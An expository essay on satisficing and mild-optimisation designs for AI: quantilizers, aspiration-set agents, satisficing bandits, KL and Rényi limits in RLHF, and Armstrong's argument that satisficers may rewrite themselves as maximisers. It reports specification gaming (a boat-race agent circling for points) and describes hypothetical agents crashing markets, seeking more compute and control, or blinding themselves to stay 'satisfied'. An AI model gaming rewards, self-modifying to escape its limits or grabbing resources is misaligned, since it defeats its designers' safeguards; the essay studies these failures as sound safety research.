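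She follows the first of the four satisficing rules, search and stop, even though she is maximising her expected profit. If we only saw her accept an offer of 0.83, we couldn't tell whether she had calculated her threshold or felt that 0.8 was enough. But she would change her threshold if c changed. She also needs to know how the offers are distributed, which is the kind of information Simon thought real sellers lacked.

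### How people stop

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested whether people stop at a threshold like this. They asked students at New York University to choose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as three or seven additions and subtractions. The amounts averaged about $4 and never exceeded $35. The students knew how the amounts were distributed, but they had to do the arithmetic to learn what an option was worth.

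In the plain version of the experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option in almost 38% of rounds and gave up an average of $3.12 a round, or 17% of what they could have won. They missed it 7% of the time with ten simple options and 65% of the time with forty complicated ones.

Because a final choice doesn't show how someone searched, a second version paid 76 students according to which option they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. They didn't know the moment in advance, so their best strategy was to keep the best option found so far selected, and their clicks left a record of the search. Of the 76 students, 68 switched from lower to higher values much more consistently than they would have by clicking at random.

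Caplin and colleagues then estimated the value at which these students stopped. On lists of ten it was $9.54 for simple options and $6.36 for complicated ones, and on lists of forty it was $15.54 and $10.84. A fixed threshold for each kind of list fitted about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue when the options were simple and 78% when they were complicated; guessing would have fitted 50%. A rule of stopping after a fixed time fitted badly, because students who found a high value early stopped early. Arithmetic mistakes also explained the choices poorly, because students who looked at everything and merely miscalculated would have switched to worse options far more often than these students did.

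Most of these students stopped at a threshold and lowered it when looking was harder, as the formula predicts. But they also raised it on longer lists. The formula predicts no such change, because another look costs the same and is as likely to turn up something good whether the list has ten options or forty. In the plain version, the estimated thresholds for simple options were $10.05 on lists of ten and $16.38 on lists of forty. According to the formula, students with these thresholds were behaving as if a look cost them about 32 cents on a short list and about 6 cents on a long one.

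Because the payment moment was random, a further improvement was less likely to affect the students' pay the longer they searched, so they should also have lowered their thresholds during each round. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that they did, and suggest that the students may have been following a rule of thumb that works adequately in many situations, as Simon originally proposed. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), who tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure, also found a stopping rule with features of both optimal search and satisficing. These results are good evidence that people stop early, but much weaker evidence that they stop at the best point.

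### Deciding how long to decide

It's not obvious how an agent could find the best point to stop. Working out the right threshold takes time, so the agent should first work out how much time to spend on that, and so on. Ortega and Braun describe this as a paradox, because an agent with limited resources would have to solve a harder problem than an agent without limits, finding the best choice while also accounting for the resources used to find it.

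One way to avoid this problem is to look only one step ahead. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006) tested such a shortcut experimentally in *Costly Information Acquisition*, in which people search as if their next set of looks were their last. This shortcut gives the house seller exactly the right answer if she can go back to earlier offers, because the condition for v compares the gain from just one more look with its cost. It can stop the search too soon in problems where early looks are useful only because of what they make possible later.

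Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by changing what we optimise. A perfect maximiser would work out its best action instantly, which no real machine can do outside trivial environments. A chess program that searches until it finds the right move may take 10^50 times too long. A program that also optimises its own deliberation must spend time on that too.

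Russell and Subramanian therefore compare whole programs, given a particular machine and a set of environments, each with a probability. For every program the machine can run, they consider the expected utility of running it, including the effects of any delay. A program with the highest expected utility is bounded-optimal. Such a program must exist for, say, tournament chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, because the memory can hold only finitely many programs. They don't claim to know which one it is.

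The best program may use a procedure that recommends worse actions but finishes sooner. In one of their examples, a deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds. One procedure takes seven seconds and recommends an action worth 0.7, and another takes five seconds and recommends one worth 0.5. The slower procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.21 on average, while the faster one finishes in time half the time and is worth 0.25. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the action's value by a fixed amount, they prove that the best program runs the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the value lost while it runs.

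This removes the regress for the agent, which just runs its program and doesn't have to reason about how long to think. But someone has to choose the program, and that takes effort too. The effort is often worthwhile, because a designer does the work once and the program may then make millions of decisions. Ortega and Braun answer the regress differently. Their agent searches at random until its resources run out, and only an outside observer describes the result as a trade-off between utility and resource use.

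Both answers explain how an agent could stop at the right point without calculating where that point is, but neither shows that real agents stop close to it. A designer with a limited budget may also settle for a program that is good enough, and the agent could then stop much too early or much too late.

### Putting a price on information

Ortega and Braun's model replaces the cost of each look with a cost per unit of information. The agent starts with a probability p0(x) of taking each option x, which represents what it would do out of habit, without thinking. Thinking changes these probabilities to p(x). The model measures the size of the change by the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence,

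KL(p‖p0) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/p0(x)],

where the sum runs over all the options. The divergence is zero if p and p0 are the same, and it grows as the agent concentrates on options that it would rarely have taken out of habit. Suppose it was equally likely to take any of eight options and is now certain to take one of them. The divergence is then log 8, which is three bits if we use logarithms to base 2. Settling on an option that had a chance of one in a thousand takes about ten bits.

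The agent chooses p to maximise

E[U] − KL(p‖p0)/β.

Here 1/β is the price of a unit of information, measured in utility, so a high β means that thinking is cheap. With natural logarithms, the solution is

p(x) = p0(x) exp(βU(x))/Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, call this solution p\*. We can rewrite the quantity the agent maximises as (log Z)/β − KL(p‖p\*)/β. The first term doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative, so the agent does best by making the second term zero, which means choosing p = p\*.

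Suppose the antelope is equally likely to run left or right out of habit, and running left has a utility 1 higher. With β = 0 it can't deliberate at all, and runs left half the time. With β = 1 it runs left 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99% of the time. As β grows without limit, it becomes a perfect maximiser. At any finite β above 0, the agent is more likely to take better options but not certain to, and it has no aspiration level.

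The model comes from physics, where the same expression appears as a difference in free energy. Pushing a gas molecule into one half of its box fixes one bit of information and takes work. Setting a door to "open" or a train to "facing north" also fixes one bit but takes far more work. The work needed to fix a bit therefore depends on the machinery, although physics sets a minimum.

Ortega and Braun link the model to satisficing with an urn of balls numbered 1 to 10, in which fewer than 2% are tens. An agent draws balls, putting each one back, and keeps the highest number it has seen. Each draw makes a high number more likely but adds less than the one before. At a cost of 0.02 per draw, the best number of draws is about 35. They prove that β plays much the same role as the number of draws, but the theorem guarantees a close match only for many draws, when both agents nearly always get the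 maximum.

The figure of 35 draws also applies only if the agent fixes the number in advance. An agent that looks at each ball before deciding whether to draw again should use the seller's rule and stop as soon as it draws a 9 or a 10, which takes 18 draws on average.

The model's main weakness is how it measures effort. Pressing one of two buttons to say whether a thousand-digit number is prime counts as at most one bit if both buttons were equally likely beforehand, however much arithmetic the answer took. Ortega and Braun derive their measure from several assumptions, including that it depends only on probabilities, and they leave for future work how it relates to the time and memory that algorithms need. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) sets up the trade-off with a general processing cost that depends on p0 and p. This allows other measures, but the exponential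 formula may not hold for them.

### Finding a good slot machine

Unlike the house seller, who knows what an offer is worth as soon as she sees it, an agent can often learn how good an option is only by trying it many times. Computer scientists study this problem with the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines (the arms) whose average payouts are unknown. A learner chooses one arm to play in each of T rounds. Its regret is how much less it can expect to win in total than if it played the best arm every time.

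If the learner knows nothing about the payouts in advance, its regret grows at least in proportion to log T. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) starts from this standard result. Regret keeps growing because an arm that did badly at first may only have been unlucky, so a learner that wants the best arm has to keep going back to check, though less and less often.

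A satisficing learner has a threshold S and is penalised only for falling short of it. In the definition from *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), playing an arm with an average payout of m adds max(S − m, 0) to the learner's satisficing regret. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024) prove in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* that an algorithm called SELECT can keep the expected total below a fixed limit no matter how long it plays. SELECT uses a standard learning algorithm to find a promising arm and tries that arm a set number of times. It then keeps playing the arm unless a cautious estimate of its average payout falls below S, in which case it looks for another.

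For the limit to hold, the learner must know S in advance, and at least one arm must have an average payout above S. With K arms, no algorithm can guarantee a limit much lower than K divided by the gap between the best arm's average payout and S, so a gap ten times narrower means about ten times as much regret. If no arm reaches S, SELECT guarantees only that its ordinary regret grows no faster than that of the standard algorithm it uses. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) shows that some other satisficing learners never settle down in this case.

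The learner also can't test the arms for a while, pick one and stop checking it. However long the test, there is some chance that the learner picked a bad arm, and if it did, its loss grows with every play. SELECT stops trying other arms but keeps checking the one it has.

The two kinds of regret measure different losses, so comparing log T with a fixed limit makes satisficing look better than it is. Suppose three arms have average rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and the threshold is 0.6. A satisficer that settles on the second arm has no further satisficing regret, but it earns 0.1 less per play than it could, or 100,000 less over a million plays. The maximiser's regret can grow as slowly as log T, which only doubles between a thousand plays and a million.

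Some of the advantage also comes from being given a threshold. If S lies halfway between the averages of the best arm and the second best, only the best arm is satisfactory, so a satisficer has to find it. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi argue that even ordinary regret then stays finite, though they acknowledge that their proof relies on approximations. Feng and colleagues describe earlier algorithms that also keep regret finite when they know the best arm's average payout. A learner that knows what counts as a good payout need not keep checking whether a neglected arm is better. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) extends the fixed limit on satisficing regret to learners with several objectives, but the learner needs a target for each one. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may have no good way to choose these targets.

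### What happens when thinking gets cheaper

A threshold that depends on cost is not a lasting safeguard, because it rises when computation gets cheaper. The house seller who was content with 0.8 holds out for 0.98 once each look costs a hundredth as much. The lower cost raises her expected profit by 0.18, so she should be willing to pay up to that much per sale to make looking this cheap. Similarly, an AI limited by its computing costs has a reason to acquire more and better computers.

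The threshold cannot exceed 1 when offers lie between 0 and 1, but if offers have no upper limit, it keeps rising as the cost falls. For example, if offers follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the same condition gives v = ln(1/c). The threshold is then 3.9 at a cost of 0.02 and 8.5 at a cost of 0.0002.

In Ortega and Braun's model the change can be abrupt. Suppose an agent has an ordinary plan and an extreme one whose utility is 10 higher, but out of habit it would choose the extreme plan only one time in a million. With β = 1, it chooses the extreme plan about 2% of the time. With β = 2, which halves the cost of thinking, it chooses that plan 99.8% of the time.

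Even when thinking takes a lot of time or computation, that doesn't make an agent prefer mild options. The seller accepts the first offer above her threshold, and an agent that follows the same rule will accept an extreme plan if that is the first acceptable one it finds.

Defenders of this view can reply that computation is only one of the costs of choosing. Testing a drug may mean waiting a year to see what happens to patients, and a faster computer doesn't shorten that wait. Suppose each look costs 0.02 for a physical experiment plus 0.0002 for computation. Removing the computation cost raises the seller's threshold only from 0.799 to 0.8. In tasks like this, the cost of choosing could limit even an agent with almost unlimited computing power, apart from any bottlenecks in producing what it has chosen.

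I think this reply is right about many tasks, but it gives less protection than these numbers imply, because cheap computation can also improve the options that the agent tests. If computation could screen out the worse half of the options at no cost, the rest would lie between 0.5 and 1, and the threshold would rise to 0.86 even though each experiment still cost 0.02.

Some agents also lose more by waiting than others do. Russell and Subramanian's examples include consulting a lawyer and keeping a taxi waiting, where someone pays for every minute. An agent that values a result next year as much as the same result today, and has no deadline or rival, loses very little by waiting for a long series of experiments to finish.

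## The view that agents can be built to stop at good enough

Even if capable agents tend to maximise and cheaper computing keeps raising their standards, people may still be able to design agents that stop early. The main reason to do so is that people rarely manage to write down everything they care about. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes a learning program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It got a high score by going round in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, but never finished the race.

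This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it strongly. Among ordinary races, a higher score probably means better racing, but the highest scores come from going in circles.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this in two theorems. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a measured reward causes a catastrophe, unless the reward contains an astronomical number of bits of information about what people want. The agent would do better to ignore the reward and follow the best policy available without it. But an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can do better than that policy by using the same flawed reward. A flawed goal can therefore be useful if the agent pursues it only to a limited extent, and the designer has to work out where to set the limit.

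### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an answer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work, which she published in 2016. Her example is an AI told to make money on the stock market, with a utility function that does not account for whether it crashes the market.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives each action a probability. It could describe how likely a human trader would be to take each action. The quantilizer then works as follows:

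1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Go down the ranking from the top, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, count only the part that fits.
3. Pick one of the counted actions at random, giving each its counted probability divided by q.

Here is how this works with some invented numbers for the trader:

| Action | Profit | Human trader | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Maximiser |
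|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the money in the bank | $1,000 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | $6,000 | 41% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Buy undervalued shares | $9,000 | 8% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Trade quickly on the news | $12,000 | 0.9999% | 9.999% | 99.99% | 0 |
| Crash the market and bet on the fall | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Average profit | | $3,801 | $9,010 | $12,099 | $1,000,000 |

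The maximiser crashes the market. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes more than three times as much as the human trader and crashes the market one time in ten thousand.

The guarantee behind these numbers takes two lines to prove. Write D(a) for the base probability of action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Then Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Actions above the cut-off get exactly D(a)/q, actions below it get zero, and an action that only partly fits gets something in between. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be zero but not negative. The expected harm is

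E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = E_D[c]/q.

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If a catastrophe has a probability of 10^-6 under the base distribution, its probability under a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most 10^-4.

This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The proof works for every possible c, including kinds of harm the designers never thought of, which is the main attraction of the design. The need to cover every c also explains why the agent picks at random. If it always took one particular action, and that action happened to be the harmful one, its harm could be far more than 1/q times the average.

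A quantilizer also has the highest expected utility possible under this guarantee. If another agent takes some action a with probability above D(a)/q, and all the harm comes from that action, the agent's expected harm is more than 1/q times that of the base distribution. Any agent with the same guarantee must therefore keep every action's probability at or below D(a)/q. Within those limits, it maximises expected utility by giving each action as much probability as allowed, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities sum to 1, as a quantilizer does.

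However, the guarantee is only relative. If one human action in fifty led to catastrophe, the limit on the probability of catastrophe for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would be 200%, so the guarantee would provide no protection.

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, includes a 2023 question about why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution. In the table, discarding the top millionth would remove the market crash and change almost nothing else. An agent that draws from the top 10% but leaves out the top 1% has a guarantee of 1/0.09, or about 11, instead of 10. This weaker guarantee is worth accepting if the harmful actions are at the very top of the ranking. If they are spread evenly through the top tenth, the agent gives up its best harmless actions and is no safer.

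### Repeated choices

The guarantee becomes much weaker if an agent quantilizes many choices separately. Suppose an agent presses one digit on a keypad every hour for ten hours, and one ten-digit code opens the gates of a dam. Under the base distribution every digit is equally likely, so the chance of entering the code is 10^-10. If the agent's utility function ranks the next digit of the code highest each time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will always choose it, because no other digit is in the top tenth. The agent is then certain to enter the whole code, which makes the disaster 10^10 times as likely as under the base distribution.

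Each choice multiplies the probability of an action by at most 10, so ten independent choices can multiply the probability of a sequence by up to 10^10. If the agent instead ranks whole sequences and draws once from the top tenth, the chance of entering the code is at most 10^-9.

The problem arises only when harm depends on a combination of choices. If each press did separate damage, the expected damage from each press, and therefore the expected total, would be at most ten times what it is under the base distribution. But a designer can't count on this, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something dangerous, such as building a weapon.

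Quantilizing whole plans keeps the guarantee but achieves less than quantilizing each choice separately. Suppose an agent makes ten choices, and under the base distribution each yields a utility uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the average total is 5. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.1 averages 9.5. An agent that draws from the top tenth of whole plans averages about 6.6, because a plan can be in the top tenth without having ten excellent steps. To average 9.5, it would need a q of about 7 × 10^-10, and the factor in its guarantee would exceed a billion. Consistently excellent sequences are very rare under the base distribution, so an agent that reliably produces them can't stay close to it.

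### Choosing the base distribution

With q = 1 a quantilizer simply imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser among the actions that the base distribution includes. In between, it depends on the base distribution to make bad ideas rare. MIRI gives the example of an AI that could reduce cancer rates by increasing some other fatal illness. If the base distribution makes this plan very unlikely, the quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it even if its utility function ranks it highly. (The same might stop it from rewriting itself as a maximiser.)

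A designer doesn't need a complete list of actions. A program can draw a hundred plans from a model of human behaviour and carry out the one with the highest expected utility. The chance that it carries out a given plan is at most a hundred times the plan's base probability, because it can only choose from the plans it drew. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same guarantee, although the program's average utility may be slightly lower.

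The probabilities of rare actions are harder to get right. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can multiply the probabilities in its model by up to 100. If human traders crash the market one time in a million but the model's estimate is one in ten thousand, the quantilizer may crash it one time in a hundred. Estimating such small probabilities takes an enormous number of examples of human behaviour.

The base distribution also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. Suppose only one plan in 10^12 would cure cancer, because no human is likely to think of it. To have a good chance of choosing such a plan, the agent needs a q of about 10^-12. The guarantee then allows it to choose an equally rare disastrous plan. Arbital similarly objects that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable as things stand, a quantilizer would probably choose policies that fall short of them.

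The LessWrong index describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. This seems too harsh for tasks people already do fairly well, since drawing a hundred plans and taking the best is easy. But it is fair for tasks no human can do, which are the ones people most want a very capable AI for.

### When imitation or maximising does better

To find out when quantilizing is the right choice, Carey splits an agent's performance into the measured reward U and an unmeasured part I. He assumes that I averages at least −k under the base distribution. This is plausible because people probably don't keep damaging the things they care about, even if they forget to mention some of them.

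Suppose first that the unmeasured part can only be harm. A quantilizer then averages at least E_Q[U] − k/q, and for the right q no other strategy has a better guarantee. If crashing the market does $100 million of damage and nothing else in the table does any, the human trader causes $100 of damage on average, which leaves $3,701 of profit. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 is left with $8,010, but with q = 0.01 only $2,099, because the extra $3,089 of profit comes with an extra $9,000 of damage. If a crash does $3 billion of damage, imitating the human leaves $801, and every q below 1 leaves less.

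The result changes if actions can have large unmeasured benefits. Suppose that unmeasured harm is limited to some amount c but unmeasured benefits have no limit. Carey proves that either maximising U or imitating the demonstrations then has the best guarantee, and a quantilizer in between has a worse one, because the benefits may come from actions that the quantilizer never takes. For example, the traders who leave their money in the bank may be keeping the bank in business. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never leaves its money there, so it can incur the full harm c, as a maximiser can, while getting less measured reward.

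If unmeasured harms and benefits are both unlimited, exactly imitating human behaviour is the only strategy with any guarantee. Large harms and benefits may cancel out in human behaviour, and an agent that behaves differently can keep the harms and lose the benefits. This is a serious problem for an AI with a broad task, because almost anything it does could have large effects in the long run. A quantilizer makes more sense for a narrow task in which the worst mistakes are much larger than any hidden benefit.

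Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple video games, rewarding them in each for something slightly different from what he wanted. In *Mountain Car*, where a car has to reach a finishing line on a hill, the reward was based on how far to the right the car was. In *Hopper*, a one-legged robot that should hop forwards was rewarded for leaning forwards. In *Video Pinball*, the reward was the game's own score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey counted this as cheating. He trained the quantilizers to copy the best-scoring games from collections of 901, 3,835 and 380 played by humans.

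The maximisers exploited the flawed reward in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers by Carey's true measure. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in *Hopper*, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. The theory offers a guarantee only for pinball, where whatever the flawed reward leaves out can only be harmful, so it didn't predict which game would suit quantilizers best. The experiments were small and used programs that only approximated a quantilizer, and they give little reason to prefer quantilizing to imitation in general.

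### Why a limit on KL divergence is weaker

Developers of language models already use a restraint that looks similar. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model to score highly on a reward learned from people's judgements, and often subtract a penalty for its KL divergence from the starting model.

A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most log(1/q), which is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. But a limit on KL divergence doesn't limit how much more likely any one action becomes. Suppose the original model would produce a certain output once in 10^12 attempts, and the trained model produces it once in a thousand. The output is now a billion times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.03 bits, because the model behaves as before the other 99.9% of the time.

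Whether this matters depends on how likely very large errors in the reward are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors are light-tailed, meaning very large ones are extremely rare, relaxing the KL penalty lets the best policy reach an arbitrarily high true utility. When errors are heavy-tailed, very large ones are much more common, and some policies get an arbitrarily high measured reward while being no more useful than the original model.

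Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is e^-x, a light-tailed distribution. A once-in-10^12 error is then about 28, and a model that produces an output with such an error once in a thousand attempts raises its average reward by about 0.03. If the chance is 1/x² instead, which is heavy-tailed, the once-in-10^12 error is a million, and the same change raises the average reward by 1,000. In the heavy-tailed case, the model can raise its reward without limit by moving to still rarer outputs, while keeping its KL divergence just as small. The outputs need not be any good, because all the extra reward comes from the error.

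Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of some existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so their measurements don't suggest that those models have the possible failure their theorem describes. The researchers expect the risk to grow if future systems learn from other sources of reward, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

One remedy is to measure the distance from the original model differently. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures that includes KL divergence as order 1. Higher orders give more weight to outputs whose probability has grown by a large factor, and the infinite order depends only on the largest factor, which is what a quantilizer limits. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of at most log 100 at every order. If a catastrophe has a probability of 10^-6 under the original model, a limit of log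 100 on the infinite order keeps its probability to at most 0.01%, while the same limit allows about 1% on order 2 and 38% on KL divergence.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence stops the measured reward from growing without bound when its tails are "sub-Weibull", a class that includes some tails heavier than e^-x but excludes 1/x². When the divergence has order 2, the best policy drops every output whose reward is below a cut-off and weights the rest by how far their rewards exceed it. Under a KL penalty, the weights grow exponentially with the reward, so a few extreme outputs can dominate. The result improves on a KL limit, but it concerns inflated rewards. A quantilizer gives a much tighter limit on harms that the reward doesn't measure at all.

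### Aiming for a range

A quantilizer still treats more as better, but Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that doesn't in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. People give the agent an aspiration set, which is a range of acceptable expected totals on one or several measures, and its expected totals have to fall inside that range. For example, it might have to buy ten apples or oranges in any combination and pay at most one euro each on average. The agent never combines the measures into a single score, so nobody has to decide how many euros an orange is worth.

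The calculation is simple with one measure and one choice. Suppose one action is worth 3, another 11, and the target is an expected total of exactly 5. If the agent takes the second action with probability p, the expected total is 3 + 8p, so the agent needs p = 0.25.

When a task has several steps, the agent first works out the feasibility set of each situation, which contains every expected total the agent could achieve from there. At the end of the task nothing remains to be gained, so the set contains only zero. The agent works backwards from the end, combining the feasibility sets of later situations into those of earlier ones.

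Then it works forwards, passing its aspiration on at every step. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent will choose between 3 and 11 or between 1 and 5. Before the flip, it can achieve any expected total from 2 to 8. A target of 3.5 is a quarter of the way up this range, so the agent can aim a quarter of the way up whichever range it meets next. That means aiming for 5 in the first case and 2 in the second, which average 3.5. In either case it takes the better action with probability 0.25. A maximiser would take the better action every time.

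The full method uses aspiration sets instead of single numbers. After each step, the agent shifts its set to fit the new situation and shrinks it where necessary to keep it feasible. If the aspiration is feasible at the start, the expected total therefore ends up in the original set.

With several measures, feasibility sets can have very complicated shapes, so Dima and colleagues replace them with simpler ones called reference simplices. They choose one more reference policy than there are measures, and use only the expected totals that lie between the results of those policies. This gives a triangle for two measures and a tetrahedron for three. The simplices leave out some possible results, but suitable reference policies exist for any aspiration that the agent can fulfil.

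This keeps the method fast. The time needed to prepare for a task grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of situation, action and next situation. After that, the time per decision doesn't depend on the number of situations. It grows in proportion to the number of actions and only polynomially with the number of measures. Dima and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that they can always find reference policies quickly. They tested their search on 1,000 random environments for each number of measures d from one to eight, and on average it needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts.

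### Choosing among acceptable actions

There are usually many ways to hit a target, so the designer can add safety criteria. Suppose that the agent with a target of 5 can also take an action worth 6. It can then mix the actions worth 3 and 6, choosing the latter with probability 2/3. The expected total is still 5, but the variance falls from 12 to 2. In general, the agent picks one action by any criteria, then mixes in others to bring the expected total back into the aspiration set, while giving the first action as much probability as it can.

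Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria. The agent might prefer actions with predictable results, or stay close to a default policy learned from humans. It might also avoid situations with a high "disordering potential", a measure of how unpredictable the agent could make the future, whether by malfunction or on purpose. If every action has only one possible result, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sequences of events the agent could bring about, so eight sequences give three bits and 1,024 give ten. An agent that avoids high values would probably stay out of the control room of a power station.

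An agent that minimised such a criterion would bring back the problem the design is meant to avoid. Dima and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the criteria and choosing an action at random, with a lower probability for actions that score badly. They expect, as with quantilizers, that a random acceptable action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

If most of the actions available to a powerful agent were harmful, one chosen at random would probably be harmful too. A quantilizer deals with this by drawing from actions that people have reason to trust. An aspiration-based agent has no such protection unless the designer adds a default policy or other criteria that rule out the harmful actions.

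### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee keeps the average outcome within a band but does not limit individual outcomes. An agent that has to keep a room at an expected temperature of 20 degrees could cool it to 0 half the time and heat it to 40 the other half. Preferring low variance helps, but it is one of the optional criteria, and the agent may have to trade it off against others.

A designer can also use probabilities as measures, because a measure that is 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise has an expected total equal to the event's probability. The instructions might then be to make tea with a probability of at least 95% and to keep the probability of starting a fire to at most 0.1%. This limits bad outcomes directly, but only those the designer has thought of.

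An agent that has to paint a car pink with a chance of success between 0.95 and 1 is in the same position as one that follows Armstrong's rule. It has no need to go to extremes, but a drastic plan with a 0.9999 chance of success is still acceptable unless the safety criteria rule it out. The designer could lower the top of the range to 0.99 to exclude the drastic plan, but if ordinary painting works 99.9% of the time, the agent would then have to leave the car unpainted on purpose about one time in a hundred. The agent could also stay in the range by choosing at random between the drastic plan and doing nothing.

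The method also requires a known, finite model of the world in which the agent never returns to the same situation. The last condition is easy to meet for a task with a deadline, since the designer can treat the time as part of the situation, though this adds situations to consider. Knowing the model is much harder. The agent guarantees the expected total only according to its model, so if the model is wrong, the real expected total may fall outside the range. Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with one measure suggest an agent could learn the reference policies by trial and error instead. Such an agent would have only estimates of what it can achieve, so the exact guarantee would no longer apply.

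### Homeostatic goals

Living things need most resources in the right amount. Too much water is dangerous, as is too little, and extra water doesn't make up for a lack of food. A homeostatic goal is to keep a quantity near a set point. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues argue that an agent with several such goals has a reason to avoid extremes in any one of them.

One way to write this down is to make utility the negative sum of each quantity's squared distance from its set point. Suppose an agent needs 10 units each of food and water and has time to collect 20 units in all. If its utility were simply the number of units, 20 of food and none of water would be as good as 10 of each. With squared distances, 10 of each scores 0, while 20 of one and none of the other scores −200. This utility also leads the agent to collect whatever it is shortest of. If it is five units short of water, one more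 unit improves its score by 25 − 16 = 9, but if it is one unit short, the next unit adds only 1. Beyond the set point, each further unit lowers the score.

This rule also handles the room that is at 0 degrees half the time and 40 the other half. Its average temperature is the desired 20 degrees, but its average squared distance from 20 is 400, the worst possible score for temperatures in that range. The rule scores each actual outcome, while an aspiration set for the temperature applies only to the average.

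However, an agent that follows this rule is still a maximiser, and like the capped agent that keeps counting its paperclips, it can always try to make success more certain. It doesn't want more food than it needs, but it may want more guards around its food and more control over anyone who might take it. Squaring the distances can make this worse because it gives rare disasters more weight. A one-in-a-million chance of being 1,000 units from a set point adds as much to the expected penalty as being one unit away for certain.

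A designer can also give the agent set points for time and energy. An agent that is supposed to use about 10 units of energy a day would lose utility by building a fortress with 1,000. This restrains the agent better than a small penalty on each unit of energy, because the penalty grows quickly as the agent goes further over the set point. But like any penalty on resources, it works only if it covers the right things. The agent can still gain by controlling more people if nobody has chosen a set point for how many it controls.

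## Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

All of these designs set the agent's initial decision rule. A capable agent may later be able to edit its own code, or to write a second program to do its job. It then stays mild only if its current rule leads it to keep that rule.

Armstrong argued in a 2011 post that a satisficer's rule doesn't keep it a satisficer, because if it can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser is an easy way to reach its target. He concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless very well programmed criteria forbid the change. His argument is about the second of the four rules, under which an agent accepts any option with E[U] ≥ c.

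### The argument for rewriting

Suppose two agents have the same beliefs and the same options, and one maximises U while the other satisfices. Whenever they choose differently, the satisficer has picked something with a lower expected utility, or at best an equal one. Therefore

E[U | a maximiser of U is at work] ≥ E[U | a satisficer for U is at work].

If a satisficer can reach its target by some plan, it can also reach it by rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the plan to the maximiser. Armstrong argued that this is easier when the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple.

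An agent so cautious that it refuses lottery tickets that are favourable on average has lower expected utility than a bold one, so the inequality holds despite one reader's objection that cautious agents can do better. It can fail if other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers, an exception that Armstrong allowed. It can also fail if the maximiser ignores the time and resources its own thinking uses, like an antelope that studies every escape route before it runs.

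The step from "at least as good" to "easier" is weaker. An agent that rewrites its decision rule doesn't get any better at designing paperclip machines. The rewritten agent still has to find a plan and carry it out, and the rewrite adds to that work. The original agent saves effort only if it doesn't count the effort of the rewritten one.

A satisficer that already expects to make nine paperclips under its present rule also has no need to change. When a reader pointed this out, Armstrong replied that a satisficer content to remain one forever would never get anything done. That may be true of one that hasn't started on its target, but it could make the nine paperclips without rewriting itself. Rewriting itself is one of many acceptable actions, and which one it takes depends on its tie-breaking rule.

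We might try to make the agent care about staying satisfied by requiring that its expected number of paperclips never fall below 9. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent has built ten paperclips in a box, and otherwise the box is empty. Its expected total is 9, but if it looks and finds the box empty, that total drops to 0. Armstrong pointed out that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off so that it could never receive new information.

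### The game show

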